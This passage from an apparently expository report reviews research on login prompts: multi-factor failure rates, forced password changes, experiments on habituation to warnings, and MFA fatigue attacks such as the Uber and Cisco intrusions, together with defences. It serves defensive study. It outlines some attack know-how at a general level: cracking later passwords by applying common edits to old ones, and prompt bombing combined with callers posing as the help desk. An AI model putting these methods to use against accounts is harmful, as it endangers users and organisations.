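Hastings and colleagues also ran a regression that followed the same users from week to week and controlled for their device. In the first year, 1% more app logins in a week went with 0.16% more time away, and in the second year with 0.25% more. For text messages, the increases were only 0.03% and 0.04%. Number matching therefore probably caused trouble, particularly for people logging in on their phones, who had to switch between the login page and the app. But the jump from 10.2% to 17.9% probably overstates its effect. People who logged in mainly during office hours had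 the most difficulty, and they presumably included many staff with jobs like the accounts clerk's.

The failure rates from the three main studies are not directly comparable, because each team counted something different.

| Study | What counts as a failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Prapty and Tsudik | Correct password, but no successful second factor | 4.35% |
| Reynolds and colleagues | An attempt with a chosen second factor that failed or that the user abandoned | 6.1% at Illinois, 5.4% at Berkeley |
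| Hastings and colleagues, plain push approval | A login attempt that ended without success or stalled for more than 90 seconds | 10.2% |
| Hastings and colleagues, number matching | The same | 17.9% |

### Forced password changes

Failed logins waste time, but repeated demands can also weaken the protection they are supposed to provide. The best-documented example is requiring people to change their passwords every few months. The rule is meant to shut out an attacker who has stolen a password without anyone noticing, but it works only if the attacker cannot guess the new password from the old one.

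Zhang, Monrose and Reiter (2010) tested this in *The Security of Modern Password Expiration*, using the password histories of closed accounts at the University of North Carolina, which made users choose a new password every three months. The university gave them hashes, the scrambled versions that a system stores in place of passwords. They cracked as many hashes as they could, and for 7,752 accounts they then had at least one old password they could use to attack a later one.

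Their program imitates a hurried user by making small edits to the old password, such as replacing "!" with "@", capitalising a letter or moving the digits to the front. It has a list of 534 edits and can apply up to three in a row. It tries them in roughly the order that found passwords fastest in other accounts, and checks each result against the stored hash. The most productive single edit was changing a 1 to a 2.

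With this method they found 41% of the later passwords, in under three seconds each on average. This was an offline attack, in which the attacker has the hash or an encrypted file and can make unlimited guesses. In an online attack, he has to guess on the login page, which may lock him out after a few wrong attempts. With a shorter list of 50 single edits, they still found 17% of the passwords in fewer than five guesses on average.

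Users with strong passwords were not much safer from the offline attack. When Zhang and colleagues sorted the accounts by password strength, the attack succeeded on 54% of the weakest fifth and 40% of the strongest. The lowest rate, 22%, was in the second-weakest fifth. They suggest that people who have worked to invent a good password may be unwilling to do so again three months later. The compliance budget would predict this, but they did not test the explanation.

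The 41% applies only to accounts in which Zhang and colleagues had already cracked a password, whose owners may have been less careful. If none of the other accounts in the original set of 10,374 had been vulnerable, the figure would fall to about 31%. A forced change would still have kept this attacker out of 59% of the accounts he attacked offline, so the expiry rule has some value. Zhang and colleagues had no comparable passwords from a system without expiry, so they could not tell whether the rule also led people to choose weaker passwords.

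*User Behaviors and Attitudes Under Password Expiration Policies* (Habib, Emami-Naeini and colleagues, 2018) reports two online surveys of people who had passwords at work. In the survey about people's habits, 67% of the 356 respondents had made their latest password by modifying the previous one, and about 24% had created a completely new one. Two-thirds thought the new password was about as strong as the old. Habib and colleagues found no sign that expiry led people to choose simpler passwords or to reuse more passwords from other accounts.

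They also found that people whose passwords expired more often were no more annoyed, no more likely to reuse passwords and no more likely to get locked out. This is some evidence against the compliance budget, according to which more demands should lead to more avoidance. But the respondents reported their own behaviour, which may have been worse than they admitted. The difference between changing a password every month and every three months is also small compared with the difference between approving two requests a day and twenty, so the finding may not extend to frequent authentication.

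Habib and colleagues cite a NIST survey of 4,573 employees of the US Department of Commerce, who had an average of nine work passwords. NIST estimated that an employee spent 12.4 hours a year on forced password changes if they were due every 90 days, and 18.6 hours if they were due every 60, or roughly 20 minutes per change. In the same survey, 68% of employees made a new password by slightly altering the old one, so much of this time was spent making near-copies.

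NIST has since turned against mandatory periodic password changes. The previous edition of its guidelines advised against them, and the current one, *Authentication and Authenticator Management*, published in 2025, forbids them in systems that follow it. A system must still force a change when there is evidence that someone has obtained the password, an exception that TechSpot reported from the 2024 draft. In its answers to questions about the earlier edition, NIST argued, much as Zhang and colleagues did, that regular changes create a false sense of security because attackers can apply the same common edits to an old password as users do. It also wanted forced changes to be rare, because people have less reason to choose a strong password if they expect to replace it soon.

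### The cost of twenty step-ups a day

The Irvine figures allow a rough estimate of what frequent step-up authentication would cost. Suppose the accounts clerk has to approve a request on her phone before each of 20 payments a day:

- Time: 20 × 7.82 seconds = 156 seconds, or about 2.6 minutes
- Failures: 20 × 4.35% = 0.87, or about 0.9 a day

Over 230 working days, the time adds up to about ten hours, close to the 12.4 hours that Commerce Department employees spent on password changes. She would have at least one failure on 59% of days if failures were independent, but they cluster, because a clerk who has left her phone at home will fail every time.

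The figure of 2.6 minutes is too low even as a count of seconds. It rises to 3.1 minutes if we use the untrimmed mean of 9.29 seconds. Most failures at Irvine were requests that expired after a full minute, and adding those brings the total to about 3.8 minutes.

The estimate omits the larger losses. After each approval, the clerk has to find her place in her work again. If that took only a minute each time, she would lose more than 22 minutes a day instead of 2.6. The minute is an assumption, because none of these studies measured it. The estimate also omits calls to the help desk, the time people stay away after a failure, and the work they avoid because it requires a login.

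The 7.82-second figure may also underestimate the time a step-up needs, because the Irvine students were logging in to a computer and only had to check that the login was theirs. The clerk ought to compare the supplier's name and the amount with an invoice, which could easily take longer than the whole approval at Irvine. If she answers 20 payment requests in 2.6 minutes, she is probably not checking them.

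### Whether the protection is worth the time

Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, argues that people who ignore security advice are behaving rationally. The advice promises to protect them from the direct costs of an attack, but the effort of following it is a far greater burden, because everyone has to make that effort every day and only a few people would otherwise become victims. Shostack + Friends' *Rational Ignorance* (2009), a blog post that welcomed the paper, quotes its conclusion that most security advice "simply offers a poor cost-benefit tradeoff to users".

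The argument can be put as an inequality. A security demand is worth a user's while only if

*t* × *w* < *p* × *L*,

where *t* is the time it takes her in a year, *w* is the value of her time, *p* is the chance that it saves her from an attack in that year, and *L* is what the attack would have cost her.

Ordinary second-factor logins take little time. Reynolds and colleagues estimate that the average user spent 15.6 minutes a year on them at Berkeley and 22.7 at Illinois, and that only about one user in ten spent more than an hour. They compare this with the time that large organisations already require for training in ethics or first aid. At $20 an hour, the value they use in a similar calculation, the average user's time is worth between $5 and $8 a year. If losing an account costs someone $500, the second factor pays for itself by preventing that loss for one or two users in a hundred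 each year. Twenty step-ups a day would cost about $200 a year at the same rate, and would have to prevent the loss for two users in five each year.

These estimates are probably somewhat low. Reynolds and colleagues used median login times from earlier experiments instead of timing the logins themselves, and multiplying a median by the number of logins doesn't account for the extra time taken by slow ones. At Irvine, the untrimmed mean was about a third higher than the median. A correction of that size would not change the conclusion. Hastings and colleagues' results are a bigger problem for it, because they suggest that once logins start to fail, the time people spend logging in is a small part of the burden.

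Another objection to Herley is that his calculation covers what users themselves gain and lose, while an attacker who takes over a work account mostly harms the employer and other people. If a thief diverts the clerk's payment of 48,000 euros, her company loses the money. At 20 euros an hour, that sum would pay for 2,400 hours of approvals, or a year of twenty step-ups a day for 240 clerks. The company might reasonably decide that the approvals are worth the time, even though each clerk is right to think that she gains nothing from them. Herley's argument is therefore stronger against demands that apply to everyone all the time than against a check on a few actions that could do serious harm.

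Habib and colleagues' survey raises doubts about whether people make this calculation at all. Forced password changes bring little benefit, but 82% of respondents agreed that the changes made a break-in less likely, and nearly half said they would keep changing their passwords regularly if their employer dropped the rule. They had accepted a practice that wasn't worth the effort because IT departments kept recommending it. Their single-character edits look more like the behaviour of Herley's rational user, but people can take the easiest way through a task without weighing its value.

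Habituation also affects the inequality, because *p* depends on whether people refuse the requests they should refuse. If they start approving everything by reflex, the requests take nearly as much time as before but prevent fewer attacks. An organisation that responds to a successful attack by adding more requests raises *t* and may also lower *p*.

### What a fast approval means

Login records contain no direct evidence of reflexive approval, because practice and carelessness both make people faster. The quickest approval at Irvine took 1.15 seconds, and a quarter of those left after trimming took less than 4.73 seconds. Someone who approves in two seconds may have tapped without looking, but they may equally have had the phone in their hand, expected the request after typing their password, and seen at a glance that it was theirs.

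A slow approval isn't reliable evidence of care either. Prapty and Tsudik point out that the delay depends on the speed of the phone, the network and the server as well as on the person's behaviour, and that the logs do not record whether someone tapped the notification or had to open the app. A 20-second delay may be due to a poor connection. Graduate students took about a second longer than undergraduates, perhaps because they read more carefully or perhaps only because they kept their phones further away.

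Average delays at Irvine fell between five in the morning and five in the afternoon, but the reason is also unclear. People may have paid less attention as the day went on, or they may have been awake with their phones beside them by the afternoon. Different people also log in at different hours, although Prapty and Tsudik's statistical model allowed for differences between individuals.

Refusals would be more informative, but they are very rare. Berkeley users reported 165 push requests as fraudulent in a year in which they made about six million push logins. Attackers may have sent very few requests, or they may have sent many more that people approved. Reynolds and colleagues could not tell which, even for accounts whose passwords they knew attackers had stolen, because the log entry is the same whether the owner logged in or approved an attacker's request. Researchers can measure how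 often people catch false requests by sending some themselves.

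## Experiments on attention to repeated prompts

Most experiments on repeated prompts have used security warnings, such as the messages that appear before someone opens a suspicious website or installs a program. Far fewer have used login requests. The longest-running work on warnings comes from a group that included Anthony Vance and Bonnie Anderson and was mostly based at Brigham Young University at the time.

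### Five days in a brain scanner

Vance and colleagues ran two experiments. In the first, 15 people aged 19 to 29 lay in a brain scanner at the same time of day for five days in a row. The scanner used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen to show which parts of the brain are active, while an eye tracker counted fixations, the moments when the eyes rest on one spot.

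Every day the participants saw 260 images, 160 of them warnings, for three seconds each. Twenty different warnings appeared four times a day unchanged. Another twenty appeared four times a day with a different alteration each time: an added symbol, a red background, a jiggle or a zoom. The researchers call warnings that change in this way polymorphic. Participants rated how severe each warning was, which kept them from ignoring it.

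The other 100 images showed ordinary software, and 20 of them were new each day. The new images helped distinguish habituation from tiredness, because tiredness should reduce a person's response to everything, while habituation should reduce it only to what she has seen before.

On the first day, participants fixated on each warning an average of 9.1 times. By the fifth day the average was 7.35, about a fifth lower, and more than half of that drop came between the first and second days. Activity in the visual areas of the brain also fell as warnings repeated within a day.

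A drop of a fifth is not huge, although the group's conference paper on the same experiment calls the decline over the week dramatic. But these participants had to rate every warning and had nothing else to look at, so an office worker's attention could fall much further in the middle of a task.

Participants' attention partly recovered overnight. The first time a warning appeared each day, they made 0.37 more fixations on it than at its last appearance the day before. Within a day they lost about 0.25 fixations per repetition, or roughly 0.76 from the first showing to the fourth, so a night without warnings restored about half of the day's loss. In the brain scans, the recovery was significant on the second, third and fourth days but not on the fifth, which might mean recovery weakens with continued exposure. The eye-tracking data also suggested this, but a direct test found no such trend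 in the scans.

Changing the appearance of the warnings slowed the decline in attention without stopping it. Within a day, participants lost 0.31 fixations per repetition on the fixed warnings and 0.20 on the changing ones. Over all twenty showings in the week, the losses were 0.115 and 0.091 per showing. Changing the warnings slowed the decline by about a third within a day but only about a fifth over the week. Attention to the changing warnings recovered no better overnight than attention to the fixed ones, although the researchers had expected it to.

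Attention starts to fall almost immediately. In an earlier brain-imaging study, *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015) found that activity in the brain's visual processing centres dropped sharply at the second exposure to a warning and decreased further after that. Vance, Kirwan and colleagues reported the same early drop in both brain activity and eye fixations in *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs*, the conference paper on the five-day experiment.

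People who look less at a prompt the second time they see it are not necessarily ignoring it. A familiar image takes less looking to recognise, and they may still decide correctly. Neither brain scans nor eye movements can show whether they are ignoring it, because nobody in the scanner had anything to accept or refuse.

### Three weeks of app permissions

The second experiment by Vance and colleagues measured decisions. Students at a US university used their own Android phones to visit an app store that the researchers had secretly built. Every weekday for three weeks, they had to install three of the ten apps on offer and rank them. When they tapped the download button, the store listed the permissions the app requested.

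The researchers had told the students to refuse any app that asked to charge purchases to their credit card, delete their photos, record from the microphone at any time or sell their browsing data. Students had to pass a short quiz on these rules before they started. The instructions also gave them a reason to pay attention, warning that anyone who reviewed too many dangerous apps might not get course credit.

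Of the 134 students who started, 102 took part long enough to be counted. They saw an average of 4.74 permission warnings per weekday, or about 71 over the three weeks, and more than a third of these warnings listed a forbidden permission. For 55 students, the warning always had the same design, though the permissions listed in it varied. For the other 47, the design changed every time. There were 16 versions, with four in use at any point.

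At the start, both groups of students refused 87% of the risky apps. After three weeks, those with the fixed design refused 55% and those with the changing design refused 76%.

In the statistical model, each warning a student saw reduced the odds of refusing the next risky app by about 2.7% with the fixed design and about 1.2% with the changing design. At those rates, the odds halve after about 26 fixed warnings or 58 changing ones, which lowers the refusal rate from 87% to 77%.

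People apparently keep making reasonable decisions for some time after their brain activity drops at the second exposure, and their decisions then deteriorate much more slowly, over dozens of prompts. Decisions also improved a little after a rest. When a risky warning came after a break of a day or more, the odds of refusing it were about 2.2 times as high, although this result is significant only on a one-sided test, which counts evidence in the predicted direction alone.

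Another possible explanation for the decline is that students learned the warnings were empty, because all the apps were safe and nothing bad happened to those who ignored a warning. Vance and colleagues call this the "crying wolf" effect. They point out that both groups had the same experience, yet the group with the changing design kept refusing most risky-looking apps. This comparison shows that the design must have caused the gap between the groups, but it doesn't explain why the group with the changing design also got worse, from 87% to 76%. That drop could be due entirely to students learning that nothing bad happens.

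Which explanation is right may not matter much for login requests. An employee who approves requests for years without harm learns the same lesson as the students did, but from far more prompts. Participants in the NIST diary study logged in about 23 times a day, nearly five times as often as the students saw a warning.

The list of permissions was different each time, so a student had to read it to catch a bad app, just as the accounts clerk has to read the supplier's name and the amount to check a payment. The students' decline therefore looks more relevant to step-up requests that show details on the screen than to a bare request to approve a login.

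### Messages that look alike

People can also habituate to a message they have never seen before. Neuroscientists call this generalization, in which a weakened response to one stimulus carries over to similar ones. Computer messages look alike by design, and Apple and Microsoft publish guidelines to keep the look of software consistent. In one analysis, about 40,000 Android users received an average of 26 notifications a day.

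In a 2019 conference paper, *The Fog of Warnings*, Vance, Eargle and colleagues tested whether clicking away ordinary notifications makes people careless about a security warning. They paid 600 people online to sort pictures of Batman into photographs and cartoons. After each picture, a small box showed participants their score, and they had to click "continue" to dismiss it. A security message replaced the first box for half the participants and the fifteenth for the other half, who had by then clicked away fourteen.

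Each participant saw either one of four security messages or a picture of a yellow duck. The table shows how many people went ahead despite the message, calculated from the odds the researchers report.

| Security message | Resemblance to the score box | Went ahead with no score boxes before it | Went ahead after 14 score boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A website wants your location | Very close | 25% | 46% |
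| A website wants to install a browser extension | Close | 25% | 39% |
| Save a program file | Slight | 3% | 3% |
| Open a spreadsheet containing macros | Slight | 13% | 8% |

Of the four messages, people became more careless only about the two that looked like the score box. The increase is clear for the location message, but for the extension message it is significant only on a one-sided test.

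The duck was there to rule out fatigue. If participants had been tired or bored by the fifteenth picture, they should have dismissed the duck faster too, but they did not. The task lasted only about five minutes, so this check does not measure fatigue after a day at work.

I am less convinced that appearance alone explains the difference.

The four messages also differed in content. Sorting pictures of Batman doesn't require a program file or a spreadsheet, so people may have refused those messages because they made no sense for the task. The reaction times also separate the messages less clearly than the table does. People responded about half a second faster to the program-file message after 14 score boxes. The paper describes this message as unaffected, but its own statistics show that the change was significant (*p* = 0.021).

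Habit could also explain part of the result. Clicking "continue" fourteen times trains a hand movement as well as dulling attention, and the researchers acknowledge that participants may simply have learned where and when to click.

*The Fog of Warnings* (2025), a journal article by the same five researchers, reports three further experiments, two in the field and one using fMRI. They found that habituation to ordinary notifications carries over to security warnings. Making the warnings look different reduced the effect, as did making people respond to them differently. The researchers argue that the carry-over is unconscious, so it can happen even to people who know which messages are warnings. If so, teaching employees to tell warnings from notifications will not be enough.

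In an earlier plan for a brain-imaging experiment, *Using fMRI to Measure Stimulus Generalization of Software Notification to Security Warnings*, Kirwan, Anderson and colleagues proposed having users respond with a slider or a swipe instead of the usual click. They reasoned that people remember a sequence of actions as well as an image, and that an unfamiliar action interrupts the sequence.

Push approvals arrive on the phone among many other notifications. If an organisation halves its login requests, its employees still have all the other notifications to dismiss. Counting only login requests may therefore underestimate how much practice people get at responding without reading.

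### Requests that people have to complete

The experiments on warnings apply only partly to logins, because people can choose whether to proceed after a warning but must complete an authentication request to proceed. A student who refused a risky app could pick another one from the list, but if the clerk refuses a login request she triggered herself, she cannot open her email.

The difference could make reflexive approval either more or less likely than the warning experiments suggest. Approving a login request nearly always gets people straight back to work, which strengthens the habit. But a genuine request usually arrives just after the person has typed her password, so one that arrives unexpectedly ought to stand out, whatever it looks like. The warnings in the experiments offered no such clue.

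Consent dialogs are somewhat closer to login requests, because people are used to having to accept them before using a program. Böhme and Köpsell (2010), in *Trained to accept?*, showed 80,000 users of an online privacy tool a consent dialog in twelve versions that differed in wording and presentation. Polite wording and button labels that presented the decision as voluntary both made users less likely to consent, although politeness usually makes people more willing to agree to a request.

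Böhme and Köpsell explain this by habituation to licence agreements, which people have to accept before they can install most software. When a dialog looks like a licence agreement, people accept it just as automatically. A polite request with a real choice looks unusual, so people stop to think, and some then decline. The data suggest that politeness had a small positive effect of its own, but that the effect of looking unusual outweighed it.

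The study was large enough that the difference in consent is unlikely to be due to chance. The explanation is less certain, because the researchers recorded what people chose but not what they read or how many licence agreements they had accepted before. Some people may have declined simply because the wording told them they could.

#### Making the automatic response safe

Another approach is to accept that people will respond automatically and make sure that the response does no harm. In *A User Study Design for Comparing the Security of Registration Protocols*, Karlof, Tygar and Wagner applied this idea to websites that recognise a customer's computer. When a customer logs in from a new computer, the site requires further proof of identity before registering the machine.

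Many banks asked customers challenge questions, such as the name of a favourite teacher. An attacker can copy the bank's page and ask the same questions. The customer gives away her answers by doing exactly what she does on the real site, so practice makes her easier to fool.

The alternative was to email the user a link that works only once. She would normally click it, which sends it to the real website and makes it useless to anyone else. To steal the link, an attacker has to persuade her to do something unusual, such as copying it into a box on his page or forwarding the email to him. Her habit of clicking the link should therefore protect her, because the attack requires her to break it.

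Karlof and colleagues planned to test this with about 200 people, who would believe the study was about predicting which films would earn the most. Participants would log in from their own computers on seven days and could earn up to $41, which would appear to accumulate in their accounts. The first login after the fifth prediction would trigger a simulated attack. One group would see a page with a prompt for the answers to their challenge questions. Four other groups would see a page with a notice that the email system had a problem and instructions either to paste the link or to forward the email. Two of these four groups would already have received emails with warnings against following such instructions.

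*Conditioned-Safe Ceremonies and a User Study of an Application to Web Authentication* (2009) reported that email registration was significantly more secure than challenge questions. It also found evidence that conditioning had helped people who used email links to resist the attacks and had made those who used challenge questions more vulnerable. Of these experiments, this one is the most closely related to authentication, and it suggests that repetition is not always harmful.

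With this approach, a careless click is safe only if the link leads to the genuine site, and Karlof and colleagues note that an attacker who controls where the web address leads could intercept the click. A more important limit is that the approach works only where the same response is safe every time. That is possible for proving identity but not for approving a payment, because the right answer depends on the payment.

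#### What nobody seems to have tested

The obvious experiment is to send people genuine authentication requests many times a day for several weeks, add a few false ones, and count how many of the false ones they approve. No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have done this.

A recent review suggests that the gap extends to warnings in general. Chiantera, Arciulo and Di Nocera (2026), in *Cybersecurity Warnings as Safety-Relevant Learning Mechanisms*, found 17 experiments and field studies that met their criteria. Nearly all measured immediate responses, such as clicks and reaction times, and none tested whether an effect lasted or carried over to new situations. The lack of such tests is notable because the search required terms such as "learning" or "training". Those terms also made the search narrow, and the reviewers say it was not exhaustive. Some research has followed people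 over time, including the three-week experiment with app permissions.

### When attacks are rare

The experiments described so far also made the task easier for participants by including many risky prompts. In the app store experiment, more than a third of the warnings were risky, and the average student saw about 26 risky ones in three weeks. Almost all real login requests are harmless, which makes the exceptions harder to catch.

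People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Sawyer and Hancock (2018), in *Hacking the Human*, tested this with a simulated office job in which each participant dealt with 300 emails. Attacks made up 20% of the emails for some participants, 5% for others and 1% for the rest. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% level. Accuracy fell logarithmically as attacks became rarer, dropping by about the same amount each time the attack rate fell by the same factor.

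At the 1% attack rate, each participant saw only three attacks, too few to show much about any one person. Comparing the groups is still informative because they did the same job and differed only in how often attacks came.

The prevalence effect differs from habituation. The prevalence effect can make a person miss a rare attack among emails that all look different, while habituation can occur with identical warnings even if half of them are serious. Login requests combine both problems because they look alike and almost none are malicious. At Berkeley, where users reported very few push requests as fraudulent, the true rate of attacks was probably far below 1%, even counting the attacks that users approved.

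Nobody knows whether the logarithmic pattern continues that far. If it does, the refusal rates from the app-store experiment, even those from the first week, are too high to apply to login requests. A test with many planted attacks will also tend to overstate the share of real attacks people would catch.

### How long the remedies last

Changing the appearance of a prompt is the approach with the best evidence. It was still helping at the end of the three-week app-store experiment. But students who saw the changing design also got worse over time, and employees see login requests for years. The researchers replaced the set of designs every four days to keep them fresh, so an organisation that wanted the same benefit would need a steady supply of new ones.

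Changing a login page's design also raises a security objection that the experiment could not address. People recognise a genuine page partly by how it looks, so if the real one keeps changing, a fake with an unfamiliar design will not seem suspicious.

A distinct visual style avoids this problem because the important prompt can keep the same appearance, as long as ordinary messages do not share it. The 2019 experiment supports this only over about five minutes, although the 2025 experiments add field evidence. The style must also remain rare, because the clerk would soon habituate to it if it appeared on all twenty of her daily payments.

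Some designs require people to interact with the text before they can continue. Kirwan and colleagues mention an experiment by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues in which people understood the risk better when they had to highlight a warning's key words before rejecting it. Required typing should work similarly if people have to type the part that matters. Someone who has to type the last four digits of the supplier's account number must at least look at them. Number matching requires people to type a number unrelated to the payment, so it gives them no reason to check the details.

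Bravo-Lillo and colleagues' experiment lasted a single session. After a few weeks of number matching, people might well copy the digits without comparing them with anything. The extra work also uses up some of their compliance budget, and failed logins rose when one university switched to number matching.

The case for a forced delay is weaker. In *Don't accept all and continue*, an experiment with 167 participants, Gerber, Stöver and colleagues tried a timer as one of several ways to interrupt people's habit of accepting website tracking. A delay gives people time to read but doesn't make them read. Someone who gets the same five-second pause twenty times a day can easily learn to look away until the button becomes active.

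Showing fewer prompts is the simplest remedy, and some direct evidence supports it. According to a summary by Vance and colleagues, Bravo-Lillo and colleagues showed people a dialog at four different frequencies and then changed its contents. Increasing the frequency cut the share of people who noticed the change immediately to about a third. In a related experiment, only 14% noticed immediately after a rapid series of dialogs. Both experiments presented their prompts in one short session, so they show that frequency matters but not how many prompts a day are too many.

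## Attacks that send sign-in requests until one is approved

Attackers send people false login requests every day, though researchers do not seem to have done so for weeks at a time. An attacker first needs the account's password. When he enters it, the system sends an approval request to the account owner's phone, as it would for anyone else who knew the password.

Suppose the owner is the accounts clerk and she is in a meeting. If she taps Deny or does nothing, the attacker can't get in, but he can try again and make her phone buzz again. She can end the interruption by tapping Approve, but that also lets him into her account.

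Security companies call this an MFA fatigue attack or prompt bombing. MFA, or multi-factor authentication, requires at least two kinds of proof to log in. Despite the name, fatigue may not be why a user approves the request. A user might approve out of habit, because every earlier request came from their own sign-in. They might suspect that something is wrong but be so exhausted by a burst of requests that they approve one to stop the rest. Or a caller posing as IT support might have convinced them that they should approve. A defence against one of these causes may not work against the others.

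### The Uber and Cisco intrusions

In September 2022 an attacker got into Uber's internal systems through a contractor's account. According to Uber's *Security update* (2022), he had probably bought the password on the dark web after malware on the contractor's personal device exposed it. He tried to log in repeatedly, and each attempt sent the contractor an approval request, until the contractor eventually accepted one. The attacker then reached other employees' accounts, gained wider permissions and posted a message to the whole company on Slack. Uber found no sign that he had reached the systems that run its apps.

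Exhaustion fits this account best, because the attacker succeeded only after several attempts. But Uber does not give the number of requests or the contractor's reason for accepting. The contractor may have missed the earlier requests and accepted the first one they saw. Deception is also possible. HALOCK's *Uber is taken for a ride by a hacker again* reports the attacker's claim that he texted an employee, posing as corporate IT, and persuaded them to reveal a password. Uber's statement gives a different source for the password and mentions no such message.

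Cisco learned of a possible intrusion on 24 May 2022. Cisco Talos (2022), the company's threat research group, reports that the attacker had taken over an employee's personal Google account, which held their saved Cisco password. Over several days, the employee received calls from people claiming to work for support organisations the employee trusted. The attacker also sent many push requests, and the employee eventually approved one. The attacker then registered their own devices as second factors.

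Talos says the callers were trying to convince the employee to accept a request, so deception is the main explanation at Cisco. The burst of requests may have made the callers more believable, since a support technician might plausibly call about a phone that keeps buzzing. Verizon's annual report on data breaches (2026) describes a similar combination, in which attackers flood an employee's inbox with spam and then pose as the help desk, offering to fix it.

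Neither case shows how often people approve such requests. Uber and Cisco published their accounts because the attackers got in, and refused requests rarely make the news. Cisco Talos' *How are attackers trying to bypass MFA* found that users had accepted fraudulent push requests in 25% of the incidents its team handled in the first quarter of 2024. That figure has the same limitation, because it does not depend on how many people refused.

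### The first request

Responses to the first false request are better evidence of habit than responses to later ones, because repeated requests have not yet worn people down. In *Defend your users from MFA fatigue attacks*, Weinert (2022), Microsoft's director of identity security at the time, cited the company's own studies and reported that about 1% of users accept a simple approval request on the first try. He defined simple approvals as those that require no information from the login screen, such as tapping a button or entering a PIN.

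Weinert gave no sample size or method, so the figure is hard to assess. It may include people who never saw the request, in which case the rate among those who did would be higher.

Exhaustion from a burst of requests can't explain why someone approves the first one. Habit is the most likely reason, although an accidental tap or weariness from the day's genuine requests would look the same in the records. The false request might also arrive while the person is logging in and expecting a genuine one.

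One per cent is a high rate for an attacker who doesn't care whose account he gets into. If he has the passwords of 100 employees and each has a 1% chance of approving his first request, the chance that at least one will is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

Repetition can also work without exhausting anyone. Suppose one person has a 1% chance of approving each request, however many came before. The chance that she approves at least one of *n* requests is then

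1 − 0.99ⁿ,

which is 5% for five requests, 18% for twenty and about 40% for fifty. Real people are unlikely to behave so uniformly, since somebody who has just refused three requests may be more suspicious of the fourth, or more irritated by it. But the calculation shows that giving in at the twentieth request is not proof of exhaustion. The person may simply have been careless once in twenty times.

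Talos analysed 15,000 such attacks that Cisco's Duo service had catalogued between June 2023 and May 2024, and reported that users accepted 5% of them. Most users who accepted had received one to five requests, and very few had received 20 to 50.

This favours habit over exhaustion, but less strongly than it first appears. Attackers typically sent a few requests and then moved on to someone else, so few people received as many as twenty. To detect exhaustion, one would have to compare the share of people who accepted a first request with the share who accepted a twentieth, among those who received one. Talos does not report these shares.

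The timing of the attacks also suggests that attackers rely on habit. ITPro's *Cisco Talos confirms data breach after ransomware gang 'forces' incident disclosure* describes the familiar scenario in which an attacker bombards someone's phone with requests, often while they are asleep, until they approve one to stop the disturbance. In Duo's US data, however, the largest peak came between eight and nine in the morning, Eastern time, when many people are logging in for the day. Talos presumes attackers want their requests to blend in with an ordinary working day. The timing shows only what attackers expect to work, and people may be no more careless at nine in the morning than at midnight.

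The other 95% of the attacks failed most often because nobody responded within a minute, so that figure does not show how many people recognised an attack. Prapty and Tsudik found at Irvine that genuine requests also fail mostly because nobody answers them, for example because someone has left their phone in the car. The 5% could be too low, because an approved attack can look like an ordinary login and Duo may have missed some. Talos does not explain how Duo identified the attacks.

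### How common the attacks are

Microsoft observed about 6,000 MFA fatigue attempts a day between July 2022 and June 2023. These attempts are a small share of identity attacks. According to Expert Insights' *97% Of Identity Attacks Involve Passwords, Says Microsoft*, 97% of the identity attacks Microsoft recorded in the first half of 2025 were attempts to guess passwords. An attacker needs a user's password before he can send that user a push request.

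False push requests, or prompt bombing, are more prominent among attacks that rely on manipulating people. They accounted for 14% of social engineering incidents in Verizon's 2025 report, according to a summary by DomainTools (2025).

A newer figure comes from *2026 SANS State of Identity Threats & Defenses Survey Insights Event* (2026), a survey of security professionals, mostly in the United States, that the training organisation SANS Institute published in March. In its summary, SANS Institute says that MFA fatigue accounts for 26% of identity attacks. But the percentages for the four kinds of attack it lists add up to 111%, so the 26% is probably the share of respondents who reported MFA fatigue attacks. It can't be compared with Verizon's 14% to show a rise.

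Deception by phone seems to be growing. Verizon's 2026 report describes a substantial increase in attacks that begin with a false story, including calls from people pretending to be the help desk. In simulated attacks, the median success rate was about 2% for phone-based methods and 1.4% for email, though Verizon warns that the phone sample is small, at 35 campaigns. If attackers are turning to the phone, defences that only stop people from approving requests carelessly will become less useful.

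### Which defences address which cause

The ratings in this table are based on how each defence works. Only number matching has a reported effect on attacks, and few details of that effect are available.

| Defence | Habit | Exhaustion from a burst | Deception by a caller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number matching | Strong, because the usual tap is not enough | Strong, because she can't approve without the number | Weak, because the caller can tell her the number |
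| A limit on repeated requests | Weak, because the first one still arrives | Strong | Weak, because he needs only one approval |
| Holding back suspicious requests | Strong, if the system recognises them | Strong, if the system recognises them | Weak, because he can ask her to open the app |
| Phishing-resistant key | Strong, because no request arrives | Strong, because no request arrives | Strong at the login page, weaker at the help desk |

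#### Number matching

Microsoft's version of number matching uses a two-digit number. If an attacker started the login, the number appears on his screen and the clerk cannot see it. If she typed one at random to get rid of the request, she would be right only about once in a hundred tries.

Weinert wrote that number matching and additional context "eliminated MFA fatigue attacks when enabled" in studies at Microsoft's customers. With additional context, the request also shows which app someone is trying to open and roughly where they are. He presumably meant that the attacks stopped succeeding, since nothing on the victim's phone can prevent an attacker from trying.

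The result is plausible, but it doesn't separate the effect of the number from that of the extra information. Weinert also did not say how many attacks the studies covered. If 1% of people approve a false request without any protection, a study that sent one to each of 50 people would find no approvals about 60% of the time, even if number matching did nothing.

The drawbacks of number matching are better documented than its benefit. At the university that Hastings and colleagues studied, the average login took barely longer after the switch, but many more logins failed, though number matching probably didn't cause all of the additional failures. For an organisation that adopts it, failed logins are therefore a bigger concern than the extra time.

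An attacker can get round number matching by phoning the user, reading out the number and asking her to type it. Weinert acknowledges this and says that users shouldn't accept a number given to them this way. A fake login page can do the same without a call. Talos describes criminal services that place such a page between the user and the real site and pass messages in both directions. A user who logs in through one expects a request, and the page shows her the correct number to type.

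#### Fewer false requests

Microsoft later also stopped its Authenticator app from displaying suspicious requests unless the user opens the app. Thurrott's *Microsoft Quietly Improved Authenticator Security to Thwart MFA Fatigue Attacks* quotes Weinert as saying that this had prevented more than 6 million notifications, the vast majority of them from attackers. The number of break-ins prevented must be far smaller, because number matching was already in place. Holding back requests also helps by giving people less practice in dismissing them. But a genuine user whose login looks suspicious, perhaps because she is travelling, has to know to open the app.

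A simple limit on repeated requests would help less. In Duo's data, most people who accepted a request had received five or fewer, so a limit of five would not have protected them.

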